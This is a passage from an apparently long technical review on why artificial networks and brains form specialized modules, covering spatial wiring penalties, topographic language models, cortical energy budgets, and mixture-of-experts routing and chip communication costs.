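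The networks of Achterberg and colleagues became modular, with dense local groups and a few shortcuts between them, and units with similar functions ended up near one another. Yet the units used an energy-efficient, mixed-selective code. So a network can be structurally modular and spatially clustered without giving each variable its own units. It is harder to tell whether the modules would have taken on different tasks, because the networks learned only one.

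Sheeran and colleagues compared networks of this type with networks under a plain penalty on the size of the weights, Σ|Wᵢⱼ|. Both became modular during training, so space was not necessary for structural modularity. The spatial networks became more modular, however, and the same happened in a second experiment, where networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses, learned to recognize spoken digits in English and German. The whole increase cannot be attributed to distance, because the main comparison introduced the distance and communicability terms together.

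The clearer difference was in how the networks distributed their weights, which Sheeran and colleagues measured with Shannon entropy. Entropy is high when weight is spread evenly across connections and low when a few connections hold most of it. For four connections with equal shares it is 2 bits, and for four with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% it is about 0.24 bits. Modular networks trained with the plain penalty had high entropy, but among spatial networks, the more modular ones had lower entropy. Shorter connections also tended to carry more weight in the spatial networks (r = −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end), but not in the others. Spatial penalties seem to favor a particular kind of modular network among the many possible ones. All of these measurements are of wiring, so they don't show which jobs the modules do.

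For that, a network needs several tasks. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, placed 400 recurrent neurons on a square grid and trained them on 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with animals. The tasks share components, such as remembering a stimulus, so neurons can usefully specialize in a component and serve every task that needs it. The training method, called brain-inspired modular training, uses the loss

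L = L_task + λ · (Σ|w| + A · Σ Dᵢⱼ|Wᵢⱼ|)

The first sum covers all weights and biases, and the second penalizes connections between the recurrent neurons for their length. Setting A to zero leaves a plain penalty on weights, and setting λ to zero removes both. The method also swaps pairs of neurons, along with their connections, when this shortens the wiring. This is the same operation as reordering A, B and C above. Liu and colleagues needed the swaps because gradient descent tends to stop changing a network once it performs well, even if its connections are long.

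They grouped neurons by how strongly each one's activity varied in each task, then checked where the members of each group lay. One measure was the share of isolated neurons, those with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours on the grid. To estimate the result expected by chance, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times. With the distance penalty, far fewer neurons were isolated than in the shuffled networks. With the plain penalty or none, the neurons still formed functional groups, but these were as scattered as in the shuffled networks. A larger set of 84 tasks gave similar results, as did neurons arranged in a line instead of a square.

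This is fairly direct evidence that distance determines where similar units sit but isn't needed to make them similar. However, a grouping procedure returns groups even when the divisions between them are faint, and Liu and colleagues did not silence groups to see which tasks suffered. They also suspect that functional groups without matching connections are fragile. If two neurons belong together only because their inputs are correlated, the group may disappear when the inputs change, whereas dense connections would give later tasks a lasting structure to build on. If so, wiring costs could help preserve specialized groups even if they don't create them.

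The distance penalty did not harm performance. On the 20 tasks, networks trained with this penalty needed fewer active neurons and less wiring for a given accuracy than networks trained with the plain penalty. On the 84 tasks, the two kinds of network were about equally efficient.

### Topographic language models

Several groups have since given spatial coordinates to the units of transformers. These models are called topographic, after the maps in the cortex where neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. Their designers usually train neighbouring units to have similar activity instead of penalizing the length of each connection. They reason that units with similar activity need to exchange signals or share inputs, so keeping them close together shortens the wiring.

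Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a small language model on 10 billion tokens of web text. They gave the 784 outputs of each attention and feed-forward step positions on a grid of 28 by 28. For pairs of units in the same neighbourhood, they calculated r, the correlation between the two units' activity over a batch of text, and d, the inverse of the distance between them. The spatial loss for a layer is

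SL = ½ · (1 − corr(r, d))

and training minimizes the usual loss plus 2.5 times the sum of SL over the layers. SL is 0 if similarity rises in perfect step with closeness, and 1 if it falls in perfect step.

Rearranging units can greatly reduce this loss without changing how any unit responds. For example, a row might contain four units, where A and A′ always respond identically, B and B′ do too, and the two pairs are uncorrelated. The spatial loss is about 0.78 in the order A, B, A′, B′ and about 0.15 in the order A, A′, B, B′. Gradient descent, however, has to change the units' weights because it cannot move them, and it can also lower the loss by making neighbours more alike than they would otherwise have been. When the positions matched from layer to layer, the model lowered its spatial loss by passing the same pattern of activity upwards. To prevent this shortcut, Rathi and colleagues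 shuffled the positions separately in each layer.

The trained model had clusters of units that responded more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words, and smaller clusters that responded more to nouns than verbs, or the reverse. Moran's I, the standard measure of such clustering, is near 0 for a random layout and approaches 1 when neighbours are very similar. It was 0.48 for the noun-verb contrast, against 0.11 in a model trained without the spatial loss. The noun and verb clusters were strong for concrete words (0.80) and weak for abstract ones (0.23), in line with earlier findings in people.

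Brain scans gave a clustering score of 0.96 for nouns and verbs, but scans exaggerate clustering because each measurement averages over many neurons. When Rathi and colleagues imitated this averaging by blurring their models' activity, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.81 in the topographic model and from 0.11 to 0.60 in the ordinary one. Scans could therefore make even fairly scattered specialized neurons look like a region.

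The spatial loss made the model modestly worse on two of three measures. Its ordinary loss on new text was 3.075, compared with 2.966 without the spatial loss, which means that it gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on average. It scored 71% instead of 76% on a test of grammar. On a collection of language tasks for which both models received extra training, it did slightly better, 68 points to 65, perhaps because the spatial loss discourages overfitting.

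Preferences can vary smoothly across a model's grid even when few of its units are specialized. Rathi and colleagues also examined Topoformer-BERT, an earlier model that restricts some connections to nearby units. Its preferences for nouns or verbs varied smoothly across the grid (Moran's I of 0.66), but only about 11% of its units had a statistically reliable preference. The model also had less training data and a simpler attention step, so local connections may not explain why so few units were specialized.

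*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) laid out the feed-forward neurons on a sheet and used a different spatial term, which rewarded similarity between the sheet of weights and a blurred copy of itself. In language models with about 125 million weights, this barely lowered scores on the same grammar test, if at all. Neurons influenced by similar amounts of preceding text clustered together. Some clusters responded to short stretches of text, others to long ones, and one kind fitted neither description.

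In these models the spatial term clearly did more than rearrange units. The smoother the map, the fewer independent patterns the layer's activity contained. Deb and colleagues could also shrink the sheets by 80%, in effect merging neighbours, with little loss of performance in the smoothest models. This cut one model from 125.6 million weights to 102.3 million. Neighbouring units had evidently become partly redundant. A reward for similar neighbours can therefore change what units do, but specialization would increase only if distant groups became different from one another, which similarity between neighbours does not ensure.

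### The same specialists with and without a map

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative comparison in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a trained model that handles video, sound and text, and placed all of its layers on one continuous sheet, with vision beside hearing and language above both. After each layer, they inserted one matrix that spreads the layer's activity over the sheet and another that reverses the step. Units on the sheet can therefore take new positions and become new mixtures of the original units, with little change to the model's output. They then trained the model further on 4,364 videos, using the original model's captions as the correct answers and adding a spatial loss much like that of Rathi and colleagues. They trained a second copy in the same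 way but without the spatial loss.

To find selective units, they showed both copies the stimuli that Marvi and colleagues had used to locate regions in human brains, along with recordings of voices and other sounds. With the spatial loss, units selective for faces, scenes, written words, speech, language, hard problems and other people's thoughts formed clusters. The copy without it had a similar number of selective units, and they were similarly selective, but they were scattered across the sheet. The spatial loss increased clustering in every comparison, strongly for vision and hearing and less for language and reasoning, possibly because the training used videos while the tests of language and reasoning used text. It did not make the units' responses more like those of human brain regions. Across ten kinds of stimulus, the average correlation with the human regions was 0.51 with the spatial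 loss and 0.49 without it.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested whether the face cluster affects the model's behaviour. They took the most face-selective tenth of the units in the vision part and pushed their activity away from its usual pattern for faces. The model almost entirely stopped identifying faces but still recognized bodies, scenes and objects. Doing the same to the clusters for bodies, scenes or objects left face identification nearly intact. This is good evidence of specialization, but silencing the units would have provided somewhat stronger evidence. The method used here specifically targets information about faces, so it could miss contributions the units make to other tasks.

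The experiment shows that selective units do not depend on position. It does not show how position would affect a model trained with the sheet from the start, because the original model already had selective units when the sheet was added. AlKhamissi and colleagues list training from scratch as an open question. The sheet's two matrices may also explain why the spatial loss barely changed accuracy. On a test that combines images, sound and text, accuracy was 43.8% with the loss and 43.7% without it, whereas performance fell slightly in the model of Rathi and colleagues, which had to learn language and a map together.

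### Real brain geometry

Even if position only changes where specialised units form, a realistic layout might help a network in other ways. Beyh and colleagues gave each of 100 recurrent units the location of a region in the left half of the human brain. The networks had to remember a stimulus and respond only when one of three later stimuli matched it. In one group, every unit received the input and contributed to the answer. In another, only 14 units in visual regions received the input, and only 27 units in a network of association regions far from sensory regions produced the answer. A third group had the same restrictions plus a penalty that favoured strong connections between nearby regions and weak ones between distant regions.

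| Network | Final accuracy | Training steps to learn | Prediction of brain activity (z-score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 92% | 4,019 | about 0 |
| Restricted input and output | 74% | 21,150 | about 0 |
| Restricted, with brain geometry | 76% | 11,729 | 5.5 |

Brain geometry nearly halved the learning time of networks with restricted input and output, but the unrestricted networks learned fastest and performed best. Geometry seems to have helped with a difficulty caused by the other biological constraint, the restriction on input and output. Transformers do not have that difficulty.

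The last column compares the main patterns of activity in each network with scans of 100 people doing a different memory task. A score of 0 means that a network predicted the scans no better than random patterns would. Only the networks with brain geometry beat chance. However, the test requires each unit to match a specific region, and nothing in the training of an unrestricted network ties unit 17 to region 17. Even if such a network computed exactly what a brain computes, its units would be in the wrong order, and it would score near zero. The result may therefore mostly reflect where activity occurs, rather than whether geometry makes a network compute as a brain does.

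Beyh and colleagues checked whether any smooth layout would be enough. They rotated the map of regions 200 times, which kept neighbours together but put them in the wrong parts of the brain, and retrained the networks each time. These networks scored 3.4 on average, and none of the 200 layouts matched the real one. Smoothness accounts for a good part of the effect, and the actual arrangement of regions adds to it. The comparison doesn't show how brains come to have that arrangement. Some cortical maps are already present at birth, before an animal has had much experience to learn from.

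As the networks learned, their connections first came to resemble the pattern of distances closely, while accuracy was still 0%. As accuracy rose, the resemblance weakened and long connections developed. There is a similar compromise in real brains, where some long connections are apparently useful enough to justify the resources they use. The networks' wiring became more clustered and also more connected across clusters, but Beyh and colleagues did not test whether the clusters did different jobs, so these results are not evidence that geometry creates specialized clusters.

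The publicly described training methods for large language models have no equivalent of these spatial terms. A developer could add a map to a finished model, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, and then intervene on a compact patch instead of scattered units. This would mainly be more convenient, because the same tests can find both clusters on a map and scattered units in an ordinary model.

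## The energy budget

Position seems mainly to determine where specialized units end up. Energy is a better candidate for explaining why they specialize at all, because neural activity uses energy, and some ways of dividing information among neurons can use less of it than others.

### How much activity a brain can afford

A young adult's brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and a child's uses closer to half. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) calculates how much activity the human cortex can sustain on its share of that energy. A single spike, the electrical pulse a neuron sends, uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier. Roughly half of that ATP is used for currents in the neurons that receive the spike, and a third is used to carry the spike along the axon.

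Most of the cortex's energy goes on other things, such as keeping resting cells electrically charged and general upkeep. About 13%, or 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP per minute, is left for pumping back the ions that spikes let through. Each spike needs 2.2 billion molecules for this, and the cortex has about 19 billion neurons, so the average neuron can afford

3.9 × 10²⁰ / (1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 9.3 spikes per minute

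or 0.16 per second. Neurons engaged in a task fire far faster than that. Lennie took 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second, as a strong signal. If all other neurons were silent, only about 1 neuron in 312 could send such a signal at any one time.

The exact figure depends on many uncertain quantities. When Lennie chose several assumptions that all lowered the energy needed per spike, the sustainable rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second, or about 1 neuron in 53 active at once. The brain can also direct extra energy to a busy region. Lennie estimated that between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 neurons are active in strongly stimulated visual cortex.

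Later measurements lowered the estimate of how much energy a spike uses. Lennie had built on *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001), which estimated that spikes account for 47% of the energy that rodent grey matter uses for signalling. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) cut this to 21%. The earlier estimate assumed, from work on squid, that four times the minimum amount of sodium enters a neuron during a spike, but in neurons of the mammalian cortex it is only 1.24 times the minimum. Applying the same correction to Lennie's numbers raises the rate that the energy supply can sustain from 0.16 to only about 0.22 spikes per second, because the currents in the receiving neurons use as much energy as before. That would allow about 1 neuron in 230 to be strongly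 active, so the conclusion hardly changes.

The need to save energy doesn't by itself explain why neurons would specialize. A neuron that responds only to faces can save energy by staying silent the rest of the time, but a brain can also keep most of its neurons silent without any of them specializing. Suppose each face and each written word activates its own random set of 10 neurons out of 1,000. Only 1% of the neurons are active at once, yet every neuron helps recognize some faces and some words, and silencing any large group would damage both abilities.

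### Why mixing can waste energy

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that the inability of firing rates to go below zero may help explain modularity. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this explanation holds in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*.

In the simplest model, a group of neurons must encode several variables, such as an animal's position and its distance from food. Each neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, the bias. Rates cannot be negative, and a weighted sum of them must recover every variable exactly. The best code meets these conditions with the least energy, which is the average squared firing rate plus a penalty on squared weights. A neuron is *dedicated* if its rate depends on one variable and *mixed* if it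 depends on several.

Take two variables, a and b, that each average zero and are uncorrelated. A mixed neuron has the rate

z = ua + vb + β

where u and v are weights and β is the bias. Two dedicated neurons could carry the same signals separately, with the rates

z₁ = ua + β₁ and z₂ = vb + β₂

Squaring the mixed rate and averaging over the data (written ⟨ ⟩) gives

⟨z²⟩ = u²⟨a²⟩ + v²⟨b²⟩ + β²

The other terms vanish. The one containing ⟨ab⟩ is zero because the variables are uncorrelated, and those containing ⟨a⟩ or ⟨b⟩ are zero because both variables average zero. The dedicated neurons together use

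⟨z₁²⟩ + ⟨z₂²⟩ = u²⟨a²⟩ + v²⟨b²⟩ + β₁² + β₂²

The first two terms are the same in both cases, so mixing is cheaper when

β² < β₁² + β₂²

Energy is lowest when each bias is just large enough to keep its neuron's rate from going negative. The mixed neuron therefore needs β = −min(ua + vb), and the two dedicated neurons need β₁ = −min(ua) and β₂ = −min(vb). The penalty on weights doesn't favour mixing, because a fully dedicated code already has the smallest weights possible for signals of a given strength.

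Everything now depends on whether the variables reach their lowest values together. With both weights set to 1, two small data sets give opposite answers:

| Data points (a, b) | Bias of the mixed neuron | Squared biases, mixed against dedicated | Average squared activity, mixed against dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 2 | 4 against 2 | 6 against 4 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 | 1 against 2 | 2 against 3 |

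In the first data set, a and b are sometimes both −1, so the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, which raises its activity on every other input too. Dedicated neurons therefore use less energy. In the second, one variable is always 0 when the other is at its extreme, so a bias of 1 is enough and mixing uses less energy. The variables are uncorrelated in both data sets, so correlation alone does not distinguish the two cases.

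The energy constraint therefore produces dedicated neurons for some data and mixed neurons for other data. Whittington and colleagues had shown that dedicated neurons are best when the variables are statistically independent. Dorrell and colleagues found that the variables only need the roughly "square" range described by Whittington and Dorrell, even if some combinations of extreme values are uncommon. For correlated variables, they add 2uv⟨ab⟩ to the mixed neuron's side of the comparison. A fully dedicated code is best only if it uses less energy for every choice of u and v. Otherwise, some neurons in the best code will be mixed.

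For two uncorrelated variables, a and b, that both run from −1 to 1, dedicated neurons are best if a rubber band stretched around the plotted data points would enclose a circle of radius 1 at the centre. A square of data can therefore lose a little from each corner without changing the best code. With equal weights, mixing becomes better once no data point has a + b below −√2, or about −1.41.

The second data set is also a square, but rotated by 45 degrees. Unlike a and b, the sum a + b and the difference a − b take their extreme values in every combination, and the code that uses the least energy has neurons dedicated to these two quantities. An experimenter who measured only a and b would call the neurons mixed. The constraint can therefore produce neurons that each encode one quantity, but not the quantities an observer expected. Silencing one of these neurons would impair the encoding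 of both a and b.

Faces and words resemble the second data set in that people often attend to one or the other, but both variables are usually at rest, which changes the result. Suppose a is 1 when someone looks at a face and b is 1 when they read a word. Each happens a tenth of the time, never together, and each variable is otherwise 0. Two dedicated neurons need no bias and use 0.2 units of energy on average. A pair carrying (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 uses 0.7, because the second neuron needs a bias to avoid going negative when a word appears. By this theory, functions that a brain uses at different times can be good candidates for separate neurons.

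### Two doubts about the cost

The model penalizes the square of a firing rate, so one neuron firing at 20 spikes per second incurs twice the total penalty of two neurons each firing at 10. Energy budgets for the brain instead make the energy used for spiking proportional to the rate. Lennie assigns the same amount of energy to every spike, and Attwell and Laughlin estimate that each additional spike per neuron per second raises the oxygen use of rodent grey matter by a fixed 145 millilitres per 100 grams per hour.

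If a neuron's energy use is proportional to its firing rate, splitting a mixed neuron into dedicated ones loses much of its advantage. In the first data set above, the mixed neuron fires at an average rate of 2 and the two dedicated neurons at 1 each, so both arrangements use the same energy. Dorrell and colleagues prove that, for variables with independent ranges, dedicated neurons are better if energy use grows faster than the firing rate, but only that they are no worse if it is proportional.

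This is consistent with the earlier example from Whittington and Dorrell, in which two mixed neurons fired at a total rate of 2.83 and two dedicated ones at 2. Splitting each mixed neuron gives four weak dedicated neurons, which still fire at a total of 2.83. Merging the two that carry a into one stronger neuron, and doing the same for b, reduces the total to 2. A proportional penalty therefore favours concentrating each variable in few neurons, while a squared penalty favours keeping variables apart, regardless of how many neurons carry each one.

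The brain's actual energy use may not be proportional to firing either. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* accepts that a proportional penalty would be the efficient choice if only spikes used energy. But it argues that communication in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation, so a few neurons firing vigorously would use less energy than many firing weakly. This would amount to a penalty for each active neuron, which also differs from the penalty in the theory.

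The other doubt concerns how neurons avoid negative rates. Whittington and colleagues originally stated one of their theorems for any code from which a weighted sum can recover the data. They have since corrected it to cover only codes in which firing rates are weighted sums of the variables. Their counterexample uses pairs of neurons, in which one fires for positive values of a quantity and the other for negative values, so neither needs a bias to keep its rate from going negative.

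Suppose a and b are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Four mixed neurons, paired in this way, can carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 with an average energy of 2/3. With equally large output weights, the best code without such pairs needs 4/3, and no code needs less than 2/3. Pairs dedicated to a and to b would also use 2/3, so the energy constraint favors neither arrangement in this case. Mixing took more energy because of the bias, which the pairs remove. For networks that can form such pairs, including nearly all those in practical use, support for the theory must therefore come from experiments.

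### Experiments with and without the constraints

Brains process what an object is and where it is along partly separate routes. Dorrell and colleagues trained a small network on a similar problem. Each image was a 9 × 9 grid, divided into nine regions, with a single bright pixel. The network had to output which region contained the pixel ("where") and which of the nine positions it occupied within that region ("what"). The network had 25 hidden neurons whose activity could not go below zero, and training penalized squared activity and squared weights.

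With the constraints, the hidden neurons divided into two populations, one for "what" and one for "where". Without them, each neuron responded to both. The task was the same, so having two separable parts was not enough to produce the division.

The choice of training images mattered roughly as the theory predicts. Dorrell and colleagues left out images from one corner of the range, so that certain extreme values of "what" and "where" never occurred together. Leaving out one such image had no effect, but leaving out more produced mixed neurons. Removing images along the diagonals of the range, or showing some of them more often, had much less effect, even when this made the two variables just as informative about each other. Networks that learned to compress and reconstruct pictures of objects followed the same pattern.

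Whittington and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on data that combined six independent variables. With all the constraints in place, the networks formed a separate group of neurons for each variable. The neurons became mixed when the researchers removed any one constraint, whether by allowing negative rates, dropping the penalty on activity or dropping the penalty on weights. Replacing these constraints with a penalty that only encouraged sparse activity did not separate the variables either, which fits the example of faces and words stored in random sets of neurons.

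Whittington and colleagues also trained networks with five hidden layers and cubed every input to make the problem harder. Neurons in the early layers, which had to undo the cubing, remained mixed. Neurons became dedicated in the later layers, where the variables were already available in a simple form. A network that does difficult intermediate work may therefore have dedicated neurons only near its output.

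The theory also helps explain why grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around, behaved differently in two experiments on rodents. In one, the cells shifted their firing towards rewards. The rewards stayed in fixed places, so many combinations of position and reward never occurred. In the other, the animals sometimes foraged for randomly placed rewards, and the cells continued to represent only location. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to track both their own position and the reward in many small rooms. The networks represented position and reward in separate neurons unless every room had fixed rewards, in which case the two representations mixed.

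This agreement is encouraging, though the theory came after the recordings. Neurons can also look mixed when researchers overlook a relevant variable. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects using separate neurons for each. Because the objects' positions were correlated, the neurons for the third object looked mixed to an observer who knew about only the first two.

All these studies measure which variable a neuron carries, which is slightly weaker evidence of specialization than silencing neurons and seeing what fails. The variables are also far simpler than language or face recognition. Energy efficiency can also occur with neurons that mix variables, as in the spatial networks of Achterberg and colleagues. Still, these experiments show more directly than those on position that a constraint can change whether units specialize at all.

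### What transformers share

Dorrell and colleagues point to two common features of machine learning that resemble their constraints: the ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, and weight decay. Early transformers had both, so the comparison is natural, but neither feature has quite the same effect in a current language model.

Many recent models use a smooth, gated unit instead of a ReLU. In a common version, the output of neuron i is

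SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (wᵢ · x), where SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so on its own it nearly rules out negative activity. But the gated unit multiplies SiLU's output by a second weighted sum, which can be positive or negative. If the first factor is 3 and the second is −2, the neuron outputs −6. Because outputs can be negative, neurons that mix variables don't need a bias to keep their activity above zero, which removes the main reason for keeping variables apart. The gated unit still acts on each neuron separately, so it might favour dedicated neurons for another reason, but this theory does not provide one.

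Weight decay by itself does not favor dedicated neurons over other codes that keep the variables at right angles to one another. If two neurons carry a and b with weights of 1, their squared weights sum to 2. If they instead carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, there are four weights of size 1/√2, and the squares again sum to 2. In the theory, the weight penalty prevents the network from shrinking its activity and compensating with very large output weights.

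The largest difference is that the usual training loss doesn't penalize activity. An activation of 50 adds no more to the loss than an activation of 0.5 if the predictions are equally good. The larger activation doesn't normally take more computation either, because a chip that multiplies two full matrices performs the same number of operations whatever the numbers are, unless the software can skip the zeros. Large models do save computation by sending each token to only a few groups of neurons, but the designers build those groups into the architecture.

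The residual stream, the list of numbers that carries a token from layer to layer, fits the theory's assumptions even less well. Its entries can be negative, and large values carry no penalty. Most designs rescale the list before each layer uses it, so doubling every entry makes little difference to what the next layer receives. The theory therefore gives no reason to favour one rotation of the list over another.

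The experiments by Whittington and colleagues suggest that these gaps matter. In their simple setting, a network whose activations couldn't go below zero, trained with a penalty on weights but not on activity, developed neurons that mixed several factors. That network is roughly an older transformer's feed-forward layer with weight decay. Other researchers argue that networks can specialize without energy pressure. If so, that specialization needs a different explanation, and the brain's energy limits are poor evidence for it.

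It is also unclear whether penalizing activity would divide a large language model into modules. The main theorem assumes that there are more neurons than variables. A model trained on much of the internet probably has to track far more things than it has neurons in any layer, so each thing cannot have its own neuron. Rare combinations are another problem, because the theory requires the network to represent every input perfectly. In a small example, Dorrell and colleagues placed data at the four corners of a square, with a probability of only 1% at one corner. When they made accuracy less important relative to energy, the network tolerated errors at the rare corner and mixed the variables. Many combinations in text are much rarer than 1%.

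### Sparse activity without a penalty

Some transformers activate only a small share of their feed-forward neurons for each input, even though nothing in their training penalizes activity. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), Li, You and colleagues counted how many of these neurons gave a nonzero output in transformers with ReLUs. The average was 3.0% in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in an image model. Larger models tended to have an even smaller active share.

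These percentages are similar to the ones for the cortex, but they measure different things. Lennie estimated how many neurons could fire strongly within a fifth of a second, given a limited supply of energy. The transformer figures include every neuron with an output above zero, however weak, for one token. The sparsity also appeared when Li and colleagues trained models on random labels or random inputs, which gave the networks no meaningful structure to divide up, so it is weak evidence that the networks had sorted their work into natural parts.

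Exact zeros come largely from the ReLU, so the finding became partly outdated when developers switched to other activation functions. A gated unit with SiLU is almost never exactly zero, but many of its outputs may still be small enough to ignore. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested finished Llama and Mistral models, which use such units, by setting small activations throughout the network to zero. This removed 40–50% of the activations with little loss of performance. The sparsity is weaker than in the ReLU models, and the Llama and Mistral models tested are now old. Developers of frontier models rarely publish comparable measurements.

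Sparse activity makes specialization easier, because a neuron that is usually silent could be silent for everything outside its specialty. But a neuron that is active for 3% of tokens could respond to legal terms or to unrelated words from every subject. Counting active neurons can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to record what activates each neuron, or silence groups of neurons to see which abilities suffer.

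## Computing and communication costs in large AI systems

A language model's training loss usually contains no term for energy, but its developer still has to pay for chips and electricity, so frontier AI has a physical budget. That budget can affect modularity if it changes how a model is trained. If computation becomes more expensive, a developer might design the next model to use fewer neurons per token. Gradient descent then has to find weights that work within this limit, so the cost can influence what the model learns. If the developer instead moves a finished model to more efficient chips, its weights stay the same.

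The mixture-of-experts is the most important design that limits computation during training. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes it as central to many of the best open and proprietary language models.

### How a router chooses experts

In a mixture-of-experts transformer, many small feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the single large one in most layers. When a token's list of numbers x reaches such a layer, a router computes a score rᵢ for each expert i, using weights that it learns during training. In the standard method, as Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, describe it, the layer turns the scores into probabilities,

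pᵢ = e^(rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ)

and only the k experts with the highest probabilities process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities:

y = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Many models also have one or two shared experts that process every token.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the output is 0.64 · E₁(x) + 0.24 · E₂(x), and experts 3 and 4 do no computation. They also learn nothing from this token, because gradient descent changes only the experts that contributed to the output. Different experts therefore learn from different tokens, so they can specialize.

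It can also lead to a few experts doing nearly everything. An expert that receives more tokens improves faster, which encourages the router to use it even more. Most of the chips then wait for the few that hold the popular experts. To prevent this, developers use load balancing. A common version adds a small multiple of this term to the training loss:

L_balance = n · Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts and k = 1, the term is 1 if the router spreads tokens and probability evenly, and 4 if it sends every token to the same expert with certainty. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that mainly uses a different method for the same purpose, gradually adjusting a bias on each expert's score during training.

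### A fixed budget for each token

Current open-weight models of this type use a few percent of their weights for each token. The figures below come from *DeepSeek-V4*, the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from a South Korean government project.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Share used | Routed experts used |
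|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 8 of 256 |

Each token uses a larger share of the weights than of the experts because it also uses the attention steps and the shared experts. Not all current models have this design. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six open models, and only the two largest use experts.

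Each expert layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 routed experts and one shared expert, with 3,072 neurons each. A token uses 21,504 of the layer's roughly 1.18 million neurons, or 1 in 55. That fraction is within the range of Lennie's estimates for the share of cortical neurons that can be strongly active at once, but the model's limit works quite differently from a metabolic one.

The model uses the same number of experts for every token, so it can't shift computation from easy words to hard ones, whereas a brain can direct extra energy to a busy region. Fixing the number of experts also doesn't penalize strong activity within a chosen expert, so it doesn't support Dorrell and colleagues' argument for dedicated neurons.

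Unused experts are not free either. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, point out that all of them must stay in memory while the model runs, and that a chip has to fetch an expert's weights before using them. If the chips process B tokens at once and each token uses k of E experts, the average expert receives

B · k / E

tokens. With 64 tokens and 6 of 384 experts, that is one token per expert. An ordinary layer would use each weight it fetched for all 64. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena estimate that, on very long texts, an ordinary model of the same quality could produce text 4.5 times as fast as DeepSeek-V3. In their view, mixture-of-experts is mainly a way to save computation during training. It is a limit on arithmetic, which is only one of the things that use energy.

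Such a limit might still encourage specialization in another way. Each expert is small, and Béna and Goodman found that two modules that both received the whole input specialized only when neither was large enough to do the whole task.

### Distance between chips

A model with a trillion weights does not fit on one chip, so developers spread its experts over many. At each expert layer, a token's list of numbers travels to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. The time to send m bytes is roughly

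T = α + βm

where α is a fixed delay and β is the time per byte. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving*, estimated from measurements that the main fixed delay is 5.9 microseconds between chips in the same server and 26.5 between servers. Links between servers also carry only about a tenth as much data per second (50 gigabytes against 450). Take 1,000 tokens of 7,168 numbers each, with one byte per number. By these figures, sending them takes about 22 microseconds within a server and 170 between servers.

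The cost of communication between chips rises with distance, much like wiring cost in a brain. In Google's clusters, each chip connects directly to only six neighbours, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others and uses capacity on every link along the way. Choi and colleagues cite a system of 96 chips in which communication took up to 59% of the running time.

Designers can train a model to send less data over slow links. In *TA-MoE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how long four chips, two in each of two servers, took to exchange data. When every chip sent a quarter of its data to each chip, including itself, the exchange took 14.0 milliseconds. When each chip sent half to its neighbour in the same server and an eighth to each chip in the other server, it took 10.8. Ideally, the amount of data on each link is proportional to the link's bandwidth. Chen and colleagues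 therefore changed the load-balancing loss so that it penalises tokens sent over slow links more heavily. Depending on the hardware and the model, training ran 1.01 to 1.61 times as fast as with a popular existing system, with no loss of accuracy.

This penalty reflects real distances, unlike the penalties in topographic models, which use positions on an imaginary sheet. But it does little to make experts specialise by subject. Signals from the eyes always enter the cortex in the same place, so it helps to have visual neurons nearby. In this kind of training, each chip starts with its own batch of text, and a passage about chemistry can start on any of them, so the penalty favours nearby experts whatever the passage is about.

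A stricter approach is to limit how many machines a token may reach. If the limit is one machine, experts on different machines never work on the same token, so only experts that share a machine can learn to complement each other. Such a limit could therefore affect what experts learn. DeepSeek-V3 limited the number of machines per token, but the engineers of DeepSeek-V4 dropped the limit and instead arranged for chips to compute on some tokens while others are in transit.

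This works if the network is fast enough for the chips. For each token and expert, a chip performs 6hd operations and the network carries 3h bytes, where h is the length of the token's list and d is the number of neurons in the expert. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the ratio is

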